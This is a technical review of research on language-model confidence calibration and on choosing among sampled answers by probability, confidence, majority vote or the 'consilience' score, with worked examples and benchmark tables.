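Supervised training gave much better calibration than reinforcement learning, but a smaller gain in accuracy. ECE fell after reinforcement learning mostly because the models made fewer mistakes. The smallest model's error rate fell from 32.5% to 26.3%, but its ECE was over 90% of the error rate both before and after, so it remained almost as overconfident as its accuracy allowed.

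The starting models that Yaldiz and colleagues call "base" appear to be the post-trained releases. Their high ECE fits this, since Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found a low ECE for the true base versions of Qwen3. Only the reinforcement-trained models learned to reason before answering, so some of the difference in calibration may come from the reasoning instead of the training method.

### The answer token as a copying step

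To find out why reinforcement learning had not helped, Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 responses to each training question from the starting models. Depending on the model and task, 94.6% to 99.9% of the responses had an answer token with a probability above 0.99. They concluded that reinforcement learning had no well-calibrated responses to strengthen, because it can only strengthen responses that the model already produces.

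That can't be the whole explanation, because the reward would not have favoured such responses anyway. A right answer with probability 0.7 earns the same reward as one with probability 0.99. Yaldiz and colleagues make this point about better-calibrated starting models, noting that each reward for a right answer at 0.7 would push its probability higher.

They propose that the answer token has such a high probability because the model is only extracting a conclusion that the reasoning has already reached. Once the text has argued for B, writing "B" is almost copying. The probability then reflects how clearly the text points to B, and is weak evidence of whether B is right.

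To test this, they took a question that the model had answered with near certainty and replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning that it had written for another question and that supported a different option. Then they let the model choose again.

| Task | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA, answers that flipped | 92.2% | 96.9% | 99.4% |
| Safe or unsafe, answers that flipped | 100.0% | 92.4% | 96.9% |

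Nearly every answer changed to match the inserted text, and the new answers again had probabilities very close to 1. Because the inserted reasoning was unrelated to the question, this is strong evidence that the answer token follows the written reasoning. It is weaker evidence about ordinary mistakes, where the reasoning is on topic and may contain doubts that slightly lower the final probability.

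Yaldiz and colleagues measured calibration, not ranking, so the probability could still be useful for selecting answers. Right answers might tend to have a probability of 0.9999, for example, and wrong ones 0.995. GPT-4o's answers to medical questions had a roughly similar pattern, since the best threshold was very high but still removed most of the errors. However, GPT-4o gave those answers without written reasoning, and there is less reason to expect such a difference when a model copies its answer from reasoning it has already written.

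### Training the answer token separately

Yaldiz and colleagues then changed the training so that the reward affects only the reasoning, and they trained the answer token with a log loss instead. The target for that loss is a probability of 1 for the chosen option if the answer is right, and an equal probability for every option if it is wrong.

Pushing a wrong answer's probability lower than that would make another option more likely than it, so the model would write out reasoning for one answer and then give another.

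The table gives ECE in percent, averaged over the three model sizes. The models did not train on OpenBookQA or XSTest.

| Test data | Starting model | Supervised | Reinforcement | Reinforcement with separate answer loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 22.6 | 7.4 | 18.7 | 13.1 |
| OpenBookQA | 12.3 | 4.6 | 7.7 | 3.0 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 19.3 | 4.2 | 11.3 | 7.6 |
| XSTest | 18.9 | 9.0 | 15.3 | 10.3 |
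| Mean accuracy | 80.1 | 83.2 | 86.0 | 86.3 |

The new loss reduced ECE in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, by up to 8.4 points. It did not lower accuracy on average, though accuracy fell by 2.7 points for the 4-billion-parameter model on CommonsenseQA. Supervised training still gave the lowest ECE on three of the four datasets.

Part of the remaining error comes from the targets themselves. If an answer has a probability $q$ of being right and there are $K$ options, the average target for the chosen option is

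$$p^*=q+\frac{1-q}{K}$$

which is too high by $(1-q)/K$. On OpenAI Moderation there are two options and the models were wrong on 10% to 12% of messages, so even a model that matched its targets perfectly would be overconfident by 5 to 6 points. The measured ECE was 7.1% to 8.7%. On CommonsenseQA, which has five options, the targets explain much less of the error.

Other methods take confidence from outside the answer token. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate pair of tokens to express it. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reduced ECE from 38.3% to 4.9% by training a model to state its confidence after reasoning. Scores such as DeepConf's also include the probabilities of the reasoning text, so they do not depend on the copying step alone.

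### Larger models and conflicting results

Yaldiz and colleagues tested only one family of models, none larger than 8 billion parameters, on tasks with a fixed list of options. They chose which stage of training to report by its performance on the test set, which makes the results somewhat optimistic. All the starting models were overconfident. Yaldiz and colleagues expect reinforcement learning to make a well-calibrated model overconfident too, since the reward and the copying step would be the same, but they did not test one.

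Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested models with up to 70 billion parameters, but without written reasoning. After post-training, the larger model in each family was less overconfident than the smaller one, so the figures for small Qwen3 models may overstate how overconfident larger models are. This improvement may not carry over to models that reason first, because a larger model can copy its own conclusion at least as reliably as a smaller one. In the swap test on CommonsenseQA, the largest model followed the inserted reasoning most often.

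*Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) reports a different pattern for reasoning models on TriviaQA. Supervised training alone made calibration worse. Qwen3-14B had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 18.3%, 7.3 points higher than its counterpart without reasoning. Reinforcement learning alone raised another model's ECE by 4.2 points, to 15.6%. Models trained with supervised training and then reinforcement learning were better calibrated than their counterparts.

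The results for supervised training conflict less than they seem to. Yaldiz and colleagues trained their models on the correct options for one kind of task, so the log loss applied directly to the probability they later measured. General reasoning models usually learn from long worked solutions, where the answer is one token among hundreds and nearly always agrees with the text before it. Log loss on such solutions rewards the model for copying the conclusion confidently. The improvement from combining the two kinds of training is harder to explain, since rewarding correctness alone gives no reason to expect it.

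## Can a calibrated score still pick the wrong candidate?

Yes, a score can be perfectly calibrated over a set of questions and still rank the candidates for every question in the wrong order. Drawing more candidates can make the choice worse, because wrong candidates sometimes get the highest scores. A model may also spread its probability for one answer over many wordings or lines of reasoning, so the most probable output may not contain the most probable answer.

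### When the highest score is the best choice

Write $q(x,s)$ for the chance that a candidate for question $x$ is right, given that its score is $s$. Suppose a system draws its candidates independently and chooses by their scores alone. The best choice is then the candidate with the largest $q(x,s)$, and the highest score always identifies it if, for every question,

$$q(x,s)\ge q(x,s')\quad\text{whenever } s>s'$$

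A score that is calibrated within each question, so that $q(x,s)=s$, meets this condition. A badly calibrated score can meet it too, since only the order matters. Calibration across questions is a different requirement. It fixes only the average over all the questions on which a score occurs:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[q(x,s)\mid s\big]=s$$

*Beyond calibration* (2022) notes that people often mistake a calibrated classifier's score for the true probability for each input. The score is an average of the true probabilities across inputs that receive it, and these may differ widely. The paper measures their spread with the grouping loss.

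### A calibrated score that does worse than chance

Suppose a model produces two candidates for each question, and half of the questions are easy.

| Question | Candidate's score | Chance that it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.8 | 80% |
| Easy | 0.6 | 90% |
| Hard | 0.6 | 30% |
| Hard | 0.4 | 40% |

Candidates at 0.8 are right 80% of the time and those at 0.4 are right 40% of the time. Half of the candidates at 0.6 come from easy questions, where they are right 90% of the time, and half come from hard ones, where they are right 30% of the time, so overall they are right 60% of the time. The ECE is therefore zero. The AUROC over all candidates is 0.66, so the score seems to carry some information about correctness.

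Picking the higher score gives an accuracy of (80% + 30%)/2 = 55%, compared with 60% for choosing at random and 65% for picking the lower score. If the two candidates' chances of being right are independent, the right one has the higher score in only 36% of the pairs with exactly one right candidate.

This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend in pooled data reverses inside every group. The score is higher on easy questions, which produces the good calibration and the AUROC above 0.5, but within each question it is higher for incorrect candidates than for correct ones. Recalibration can't help, because the score is already calibrated and applying an increasing function to it wouldn't change which candidate ranks first.

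The grouping loss does detect a problem here. Half of the candidates have a score of 0.6, but each one's true chance of being correct differs from that score by 0.3, so the grouping loss accounts for 0.5 × 0.3² = 0.045 of the total Brier score of 0.22. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) applies the same idea to language models by looking for subgroups of answers that share a score but have different error rates.

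Selection can still work when the grouping loss is above zero. If the candidates at 0.6 were right 70% of the time on easy questions and 50% on hard ones, the score would still be calibrated only on average, but picking the higher-scoring candidate would be right 65% of the time, compared with 60% for random choice.

### What pooled tests miss

A score that reflects only how easy a question is can't separate right answers to that question from wrong ones. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes measuring within-question discrimination, the share of right–wrong answer pairs from the same question in which the right answer scores higher.

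They compared four scores on nine models and four datasets, using each score to weight the votes of ten sampled responses. The last column shows how many fewer responses the weighted vote needed than a plain majority vote to reach the same accuracy.

| Score | ECE after temperature scaling | Within-question discrimination | Responses saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, yes or no | 0.005 | 52.2% | 10% |
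| Stated confidence, 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 56.1% | 30% |
| Length-normalized sequence probability | 0.090 | 59.0% | 31% |
| P(True) | 0.030 | 62.3% | 46% |

The best-calibrated score was the least useful. A likely reason is that a model that nearly always answers "yes" has an almost constant score, and temperature scaling can move that score close to the model's average accuracy. The model then resembles the one that gives 0.7 to every answer. Ranking the four scores by within-question discrimination gave the same order as ranking them by savings, but with only four scores this would happen by chance one time in 24.

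AUROC has the same blind spot as calibration when researchers compute it over many questions at once. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, splits the right–wrong pairs into those from the same question, a share $\lambda$, and those from different questions:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}}=\lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}}+(1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

For 100 questions with five right and five wrong candidates each, $\lambda$ is 1%. Improving the within-question AUROC from 0.5 to 1 would raise the pooled AUROC by only 0.005. With one answer per question, $\lambda$ is zero and the pooled AUROC contains no within-question information.

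A high AUROC pooled across problems can be misleading. Bulut reconstructed a published method that predicts from a model's internal state, after as few as four tokens, whether its attempt will succeed. The pooled AUROC was 0.849, but among attempts at the same problem it was 0.496, which is no better than guessing. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness in token probabilities, which are generally better at identifying the questions a model will answer correctly than at identifying the right response to one question.

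### Why more candidates can make the choice worse

A score may favour right candidates on average and still fail among the highest scores, which are the only ones that matter when N is large. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat Best-of-N selection as a contest between the highest-scoring right candidate and the highest-scoring wrong one. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the highest of $n$ is roughly

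$$\mu+\sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}$$

The mean contributes a fixed amount to the maximum score, while the standard deviation contributes more as $n$ grows. If wrong candidates' scores vary more than right candidates' scores, the highest wrong score exceeds the highest right score once $n is large enough, however large the difference in means.

Suppose the scores of correct candidates have mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and the scores of wrong candidates have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5.

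| Candidates of each kind | Mean highest score, right | Mean highest score, wrong | Chance that the top candidate is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 71% |
| 10 | 2.54 | 2.31 | 60% |
| 100 | 3.51 | 3.76 | 38% |
| 1,000 | 4.24 | 4.86 | 15% |

A few extra candidates still help at first. If each candidate has an even chance of being right, accuracy is 50% with one candidate and 61% with two. It peaks near 65% at around five and then falls towards zero. Yano and colleagues estimate the turning point by setting the two approximate maxima equal:

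$$n^*=\exp\left(\frac{(\mu_{\text{right}}-\mu_{\text{wrong}})^2}{2(\sigma_{\text{wrong}}-\sigma_{\text{right}})^2}\right)$$

This gives 7 for the example, close to the actual peak. It is a less accurate estimate of where the maxima cross, which is at about 27 candidates of each kind.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, reach a more general result that does not assume a normal distribution. Rank a question's possible candidates by score, from $u=0$ for the lowest to $u=1$ for the highest, and let $Q(u)$ be the share that are right at each rank, averaged over questions. The accuracy of Best-of-N selection is

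$$A(N)=\int_0^1 Q(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du$$

The factor $Nu^{N-1}$ puts more weight on the top ranks as N grows. At N = 64, 47% of the selected candidates come from the top 1% of scores. Gui and colleagues proved that if $Q$ never falls as rank rises, extra candidates never reduce accuracy. In the two-candidate example above, $Q$ does fall, because the lower-ranked candidate is right 65% of the time and the higher-ranked one 55%.

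They also modelled the score as a candidate's true quality plus random noise. With normal noise of the same size for every candidate, accuracy keeps rising with N, because the probability of large noise falls quickly with its size. Laplace noise produces extreme values more often, and accuracy levels off. If half of the candidates are right, right ones score 1 point higher on average and the noise has a scale of 1, it levels off at $e/(1+e)$, or 73%. If the noise has even heavier tails, extreme scores are mostly noise, and accuracy eventually returns to that of a random choice. If the noise is larger for worse candidates, even normal noise can push accuracy below random, as in the table above.

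A top-1 probability can't exceed 1, so its maximum can't keep growing with the number of candidates, N, as the maximum of a normally distributed score would. The same reasoning applies near the upper limit. As N grows, accuracy approaches the share of right answers among the candidates with the very highest probabilities, and ranking the lower candidates well on average no longer helps.

The evidence on how often this happens comes from reward models, which are separate networks trained to score answers. Yano and colleagues scored 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairs of problem and model. Correct responses scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong ones often varied more. They took this as a sign that the problem is common. Gui and colleagues found it rare. Wrong candidates were over-represented in the top eighth of scores in only six of 65 combinations of task and reward model,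 all on one set of programming problems. Accuracy peaked and then fell most clearly with Eurus-RM-7B, which did best at N = 2 and had lost 5.9 percentage points by N = 32.

These findings are compatible, because Gui and colleagues used only 32 candidates per question. By their bound, a flaw confined to the top 0.1% of scores can change accuracy by at most 3 points with 32 candidates, but by up to 63 points with 1,000. A test with a few dozen candidates therefore can't show that selecting from thousands is safe.

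### One answer in several wordings

When the score is a probability, the most likely string may not express the most likely answer. Suppose a model is asked for the most populous country in North America and gives "Canada" a probability of 0.3 and "USA" and "United States" 0.2 each. The United States is the more likely answer, with a total of 0.4, but "Canada" is the top string. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this effect in *Surface Form Competition* and reported a related case in which GPT-3 gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but ranked "Canada" higher when they replaced "USA" with the rarer "U.S. of A."

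The ideal remedy is to add up the probabilities of all wordings of an answer, but it is usually impossible to list them all. Holtzman and colleagues instead divide each option's probability by its probability after a generic prompt such as "the answer is", which compensates for rare wordings. With the largest GPT-3 model, this raised accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, but lowered it from 73.5% to 63.3% on ARC Easy, another set of science questions.

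To check that competition was the cause, they reversed a set of questions about causes and effects, so that the model scored the same sentence after each option and different wordings couldn't compete. They concluded that competition was the main reason plain probability had done badly. Their figures give this limited support. Reversing the questions improved the accuracy of plain probability for four of eight models, by up to 4 points, but reduced it for three, including the largest.

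Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) showed in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* that if the total probability on strings outside the listed options is smaller than the gap between the top two options, reassigning it to the listed options cannot change the winner. With options at 0.55 and 0.35, the remaining 0.10 could raise the second option to 0.45 at most.

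For models trained to follow instructions, listing the options in the prompt along with two solved examples met this condition on at least 95% of questions. Competition is therefore a minor concern for most lettered multiple-choice tests. Removing it did not always raise accuracy, and some models trained only to predict text did worse when the prompt listed the options.

### One answer by several lines of reasoning

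Competition between strings is stronger when a model writes out its reasoning, because each line of reasoning that leads to an answer is a separate string. Suppose a model can reach answer A through 12 lines of reasoning, each with a probability of 0.05, and answer B through 4 lines, each with a probability of 0.10. The total probability is 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, but every string that ends in B is more probable than any string that ends in A.

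If a system draws N candidates and returns the most probable one, it returns A only when no candidate reaches B. The chance of that is $0.6^N$, which is 60% for one candidate, 36% for two, 8% for five and 0.6% for ten. If A is right, each extra candidate makes the system less likely to return it, even though the scores are the model's exact probabilities and the model is more likely to produce A than B on any single draw.

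Real models have far more possible lines of reasoning, so a sample of practical size is unlikely to contain the most probable one. Zenn and Geiping (2026) point out in *When are likely answers right?* that selection still moves towards the most probable one as N grows. They also found that an output's probability is not a reliable sign of correctness among responses to the same prompt.

Majority voting avoids this kind of competition because it counts together all the lines of reasoning that reach the same answer. In the example, A would almost always win with a large sample.

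### The limit set by the most common answer

Voting has a limit too, which Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, call the modal ceiling. Write $p_x(a)$ for the probability that the model's final answer to question $x$ is $a$. As the number of samples grows, the observed shares approach these probabilities, so the vote settles on the model's most common answer. Accuracy over a set of questions then approaches the share of questions on which that answer is right:

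$$\pi_{\text{mode}}=P\Big(\arg\max_a p_x(a)\ \text{is the right answer to } x\Big)$$

When a model's most common answer to a question is wrong, drawing more samples makes a vote among them more likely to pick a wrong answer, even though it also raises the chance that at least one sample is right.

Bay and Yearick used existing collections of samples to compare the accuracy of voting with the share of problems that had at least one right attempt. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct made 256 attempts at each of 500 competition mathematics problems. A single attempt was right about 27% of the time. Voting accuracy levelled off at 45% by about 64 attempts, but 88% of the problems had at least one right attempt. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the easier GSM8K, with 10,000 attempts per problem, voting accuracy reached 87% and every problem had at least one right attempt.

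The right answer can win the vote without a majority. It had more than half of the attempts on only 20% of the competition problems, so more than half of the successful votes came from problems where wrong attempts were scattered over many different answers.

The derivation assumes that each question has a single most common answer, that the system can recognize equivalent answers, and that the model, prompt and sampling settings stay fixed. A different prompt or temperature could change which answer is most common, and so change the limit. Bay and Yearick suggest that more varied sampling would raise the limit, but have not tested this. They found that the model's success rate on a problem barely changed across five runs.

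$\pi_{\text{mode}}$ is the accuracy that majority voting approaches as the number of samples grows, and a vote over a few samples can be more accurate. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time on half of the questions and 45% of the time on the other half, where a single wrong answer makes up the remaining 55%. A large enough vote gets the first half right and the second half wrong, so the limit is 50%. A single sample is right 67.5% of the time, a vote of three 70%, and a vote of 101 only 58%. In the measured collections, accuracy instead rose with the number of votes and then levelled off, so the losses on problems where the most common answer was wrong did not outweigh the gains on the others.

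The limit applies only to rules that choose solely by how often each answer appears. Bay and Yearick sometimes list Best-of-N alongside voting, but they also note that a perfect scorer would be right whenever any candidate was, which would give 88% accuracy on the competition problems. Selecting by probability can also beat the limit. If B were the right answer in the example with 16 lines of reasoning, a large vote would almost always choose A, while picking the most probable of ten candidates would return B 99.4% of the time.

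## Does the highest-scoring of several answers tend to be the right one?

The highest-scoring answer is not reliably the right one. Choosing it instead of a random answer from the same candidates raised accuracy by almost 20 percentage points in one test, made no difference in others, and lowered accuracy by more than 8 points in another. The link between score and correctness tends to be weakest on questions that the model usually gets wrong.

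### Choosing code by its probability

An early positive result came from Codex, the OpenAI model behind the first versions of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. A tool that completes code as someone types should show only one suggestion, and it usually has no tests to check it with. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, therefore tried using the model's own probabilities to choose among solutions. They wrote HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems with unit tests, and drew 100 solutions to each problem from a version of Codex further trained on correct functions.

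A solution chosen at random from the 100 passed the tests on 37.7% of the problems, and the one with the highest average log-probability passed on 44.5%. A selector that could run the tests would reach 77.5%, the share of problems on which at least one of the 100 solutions passed. Choosing by average log-probability therefore solved about 11 more problems than choosing at random, while running the tests would have solved about 65 more. Choosing by total log-probability, which favours short solutions, could do slightly worse than random.

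*Lightweight reranking for language model generations* (2023) compared ranking solutions by average log-probability with methods that favour solutions resembling the other candidates. It measured mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if a correct solution always comes first and 0.5 if the first correct solution always comes second. With one Codex model on HumanEval, average log-probability scored 0.60 and the best similarity method scored 0.63. For another combination of model and dataset, the scores were 0.29 and 0.50.

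Some of the gain in such experiments may come from undoing the randomness of sampling. Chen and colleagues sampled their solutions at a temperature of 0.8, because varied attempts are more likely to include a right one. For one smaller Codex model, the best temperature for a single attempt was only 0.2. A high temperature makes the model write more unlikely tokens, some of which are mistakes, and selecting by probability rejects many of the solutions that contain them.

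In *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) sampled ten solutions to each of 121 HumanEval problems at a temperature of 1, and separately made a single attempt at each problem at a temperature of 0.2. The table shows the percentage of problems solved. CodeLlama's last figure is calculated from the gains they report.

| Model | Random choice of ten | Most probable of ten | One attempt at 0.2 |
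|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 38.0 | 33.9 | 34.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 64.5 | 80.2 | 85.1 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 35.5 | 39.7 | 41.3 |
| OpenCoder 8B | 76.9 | 76.0 | 78.5 |

Only Qwen2.5-Coder clearly gained from selecting the most probable solution, solving 19 more problems than with random choice. For the other three models, the two methods differed by five problems or fewer. All four models did at least slightly better with one attempt at a low temperature than with the most probable of ten attempts at a high one, and the single attempt took about a tenth of the computation.

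On BigCodeBench, a harder benchmark, Ribeiro and colleagues used 367 problems that three larger models had all failed. Choosing an answer at random solved between 2% and 8% of them, and choosing by probability raised or lowered that share by at most about one percentage point.

They also had each model choose between a problem's reference solution and three failed attempts by other models. On BigCodeBench, the reference solution had the highest average log-probability only 5% to 6% of the time, while random guessing would have picked it 25% of the time. The models may have given higher probabilities to code written in the style of a language model, whether or not it worked. Choosing by probability is therefore particularly risky when the candidates come from several sources.

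### The same link at four levels

Zenn and Geiping tested the link between probability and correctness more broadly. They used 14 open models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, half of them base models. Eight were from the Qwen3 family, four from Qwen2.5 and two from Olmo 3. (One passage gives the count as 12, but the paper lists 14.) The six benchmarks were MATH500 (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science), three subjects from MMLU, MedQA (medical exams), HumanEval, and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as a required format.

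They produced answers with eight decoding methods, which are ways of turning next-token probabilities into text. Four of the methods work one token at a time, either by lowering the temperature or by excluding unlikely tokens. The other four aim for outputs that are probable as a whole. Beam search extends several partial outputs in parallel and keeps the likeliest, and Best-of-N selection here returns the most probable of up to 32 outputs. The last two approximate power sampling, which draws a whole output $s$ with a probability proportional to

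$$p(s)^{\alpha},\qquad \alpha>1$$

Power sampling and low-temperature sampling can favour different answers. In the earlier example, a model can reach answer A by 12 lines of reasoning with a probability of 0.05 each, and answer B by 4 lines with a probability of 0.10 each. If the first token decides between A (probability 0.6) and B (0.4), the model starts towards A 84% of the time at a temperature of 0.25, because $0.6^4$ is about five times $0.4^4$. Power sampling with $\alpha=4$ returns B 84% of the time, because $4\times 0.10^4$ is about five times $12\times 0.05^4$.

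The table summarizes what Zenn and Geiping found when they varied one thing at a time.

| What varies | Did higher probability go with higher accuracy? |
|---|---|
| The question | Usually, and most clearly on MATH500 |
| The answer to one question | Not on average, except on MATH500 |
| The settings of one decoding method | About as often as not |
| The decoding method | Not consistently |

Across questions, the correlation between an answer's probability and its correctness depended on the benchmark and the type of model, but hardly at all on the decoding method. It was mostly positive for post-trained models and more mixed for base models, whose more probable answers on IFEval were less often right. It also tended to be higher where accuracy was higher.

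These correlations make the link look stronger than it is because the main analysis sorts answers into ten bins by probability and correlates the bins' averages. Suppose accuracy rose by one percentage point per bin, from 50% in the lowest to 59% in the highest. The correlation would be 1, but the AUROC would be only about 0.53. When Zenn and Geiping computed rank correlations on individual answers, the pattern was the same but the values were less extreme.

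One study drew 32 answers to each question at a temperature of 0.25 and computed the rank correlation between probability and correctness for each question. Over many questions, these correlations were spread evenly on both sides of zero, and only MATH500 had a positive average. With so few answers per question, chance alone would give the correlations a standard deviation of about 0.18 even if probability had no link with correctness. The correlation tended to be higher for questions that the model answered correctly more often, but the results varied so much that the ranges overlapped.

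An identity in the paper shows why this level matters most for selection. Let $c$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Under power sampling, the model's accuracy on one question changes with $\alpha$ at the rate

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{p_\alpha}[c]=\text{Cov}_{p_\alpha}\big(c,\log p\big)$$

Favouring probable outputs slightly more therefore raises accuracy on a question exactly when right answers to that question have higher log-probabilities, on average, than wrong ones. A correlation between log-probability and correctness across questions does not contribute to this gain. If the covariance between the two within each question is positive for some questions and negative for others, the gains and losses in accuracy tend to cancel.

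The decoding results fit this. Changing a method's settings almost always made its outputs more probable, but accuracy fell about as often as it rose. No method reliably beat plain low-temperature sampling, even with the method's best settings chosen in hindsight. Weighting votes by probability also did worse than counting them equally in many cases. But power sampling often improved accuracy on MATH500, where the correlation was positive.

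The result for repeated answers may not be final. It uses total log-probability, and Chen and colleagues found that averaging over tokens could make a useless score helpful. Zenn and Geiping found that averaging did not change their conclusions at the other three levels, but they report no such check for repeated answers. The low temperature also left few random errors for selection to remove.

To limit the cost, the experiments capped outputs at 3,072 tokens and turned off the Qwen3 models' reasoning mode. With reasoning on, the models often reached the cap before giving an answer, so that test provides little evidence about models that reason at length. It is also unclear what the paper's 500 HumanEval prompts are, since HumanEval has only 164 problems.

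### Hard problems and confident errors

Kong, Hui and colleagues (2026) tested larger models in *Consilience for Verifier-Free Test-Time Scaling* and let them reason for up to 130,000 tokens. They drew 256 answers to each question and scored each by its top-k confidence with $k=5$, averaged over the whole output. This score can rank answers differently from the top-1 probability.

When GPT-OSS-120B was tested on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming-contest problems, its right answers had a higher mean confidence overall than its wrong ones. But on problems that the model solved less than 20% of the time, wrong answers had the higher mean, at 9.03 compared with 8.79 for right ones. The overall pattern must therefore be partly due to the mix of problems, since most right answers come from easy problems and most wrong answers come from hard ones.

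The reversal is slight. On the hard problems, mean confidence had an AUROC of 0.47 for GPT-OSS-120B, with a 95% interval from 0.44 to 0.50, and of 0.50 for Qwen3-Next 80B. Confidence, whether high or low, was nearly useless for identifying right answers on these problems.

Extreme scores matter more for selection than average scores do. Kong and colleagues found that wrong answers to hard problems had a long tail of very high scores. Yano and colleagues argue that with such a tail, the top candidate becomes more likely to be wrong as the number of candidates grows. With GPT-OSS-20B on LiveCodeBench, choosing by mean confidence improved accuracy at first, then reduced it sharply as the number of candidates rose towards 128.

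The next table compares a single attempt with the most confident of 64 candidates. The last column shows results for a different rule, described below. All figures are percentages. HMMT is a mathematics tournament for school students.

| Benchmark and model | Single attempt | Highest mean confidence | Low early, high late confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench, GPT-OSS-120B | 65.7 | 64.5 | 69.7 |
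| LiveCodeBench, GPT-OSS-20B | 80.2 | 79.0 | 81.1 |
| LiveCodeBench, DeepSeek-R1 distill 7B | 47.8 | 54.9 | 54.0 |
| LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-Next 80B | 55.3 | 53.2 | 58.7 |
| HMMT, GPT-OSS-20B | 76.5 | 68.0 | 78.0 |
| HMMT, Qwen3-Next 80B | 52.6 | 45.3 | 52.0 |
| GPQA, GPT-OSS-20B | 71.8 | 71.7 | 72.0 |
| GPQA, Qwen3-Next 80B | 60.5 | 57.8 | 65.2 |

Choosing the most confident candidate was less accurate than a single attempt in seven of the eight cases, and 2 points less accurate on average across all eight. The exception was the DeepSeek-R1 distill, a small model trained to imitate a larger one's reasoning, which gained 7 points. Measuring confidence over only the last fifth of each output, a form of tail confidence, did not fix the problem.

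The large losses on HMMT are less certain than the smaller ones on LiveCodeBench. Most of the voting accuracies that Kong and colleagues report for GPT-OSS-20B on HMMT are multiples of 1/30, which suggests that they used 30 problems. If so, the drop from 76.5% to 68.0% is a difference of two or three problems.

They also split LiveCodeBench into equal thirds by difficulty. On the easy third, the most confident candidate was right at least 99.9% of the time. For GPT-OSS-120B, it was right on 74.9% of the medium third and 13.4% of the hard third, an average of 44%. They don't report single-attempt accuracy for each third, but the model's overall single-attempt accuracy was 65.7%. Even if it solved every easy problem, it must have averaged at least 48% on the medium and hard ones. Selecting by confidence therefore did worse than a single attempt on those problems, where the choice of candidate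 mattered.

### Low confidence early, high confidence late

Kong and colleagues argue that high confidence means different things at different points in a reasoning text. Near the end, it suggests that the argument has settled on a conclusion. Near the beginning of a hard problem, it may mean that the model has committed to one approach without considering others. Their rule, which they call consilience, gives each candidate the score

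$$S=C_{\text{late}}-\alpha\,C_{\text{early}}$$

where $C_{\text{early}}$ and $C_{\text{late}}$ are mean top-k confidences near the start and end of the reasoning. In the version shown in the table, each covers 20% of the text, after skipping the first 5%, and $\alpha$ is 3. The rule leaves out the final answer where it can, because tokens that restate a conclusion have high confidence whether or not the conclusion is right. For Qwen3-Next on GPQA, where the answer is a single letter, it uses the whole output.

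With $\alpha=3$, early confidence affects the score more than late confidence does. A candidate with an early confidence of 10 and a late confidence of 12 scores $12-30=-18$. One with 8 and 11 scores $11-24=-13$ and wins, although it is less confident both early and late. Kong and colleagues justify the large weight by noting that confidence normally starts low and ends high.

On one problem about paths in a tree, only 4 of Qwen3-Next's 128 answers were right. In the answer with the highest mean confidence, the model assumed at the start that a search must stop whenever a value repeats, so its program skipped valid paths. Consilience selected a correct answer, in which the model used the first 2,048 tokens to work out where a path could begin. The example shows how an early mistake can lead to fluent, confident text, though a single chosen example can't show how common this is.

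Comparisons of right and wrong answers to the same hard problem provide more general evidence. The confidence of right answers rose relative to that of wrong answers from the beginning of the text to the end. On LiveCodeBench, this relative rise averaged 0.077 for both GPT-OSS-120B (37 problems) and Qwen3-Next (56 problems). The reported interval for GPT-OSS-120B is 0.007 to 0.148, so the effect could be very small. Consilience had an AUROC of about 0.62 on hard problems, better than mean confidence but still poor on Hendrycks and Gimpel's rough scale.

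Selecting answers by consilience raised GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy on LiveCodeBench from 65.7% for a single attempt to 69.7%. On the hard third, it was right 17.2% of the time, against 13.4% for mean confidence. The average gain over a single attempt across the eight cases was 2.5 points. Consilience beat both single attempts and plain confidence consistently, as Kong and colleagues claim, only when the best of its four variants is taken in each case. The version in the table did slightly worse than a single attempt for Qwen3-Next on HMMT, and slightly worse than plain confidence for the DeepSeek-R1 distill. Kong and colleagues chose its settings using Qwen3-Next's LiveCodeBench results, so that row is not an independent test.

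The rule's accuracy depends on whether scoring stops where the reasoning ends. When Kong and colleagues applied the same version to GPT-OSS-120B's whole output, including the final code, accuracy fell to 62.2%, below that of a single attempt.

The clearest result outside mathematics and programming comes from 2,000 everyday factual questions, with only eight candidate answers per question from GPT-OSS-20B. Consilience was right on 30.1% of them, compared with 25.9% for a single attempt and 26.7% for DeepConf. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, choosing among 32 candidates at each large edit raised the share of bugs fixed from 23.0% to 26.9% for GPT-OSS-120B and from 65.3% to 67.3% for Qwen3-Coder-Next. Those tests did not include selection by plain confidence, so they don't show whether the early penalty caused the gains.

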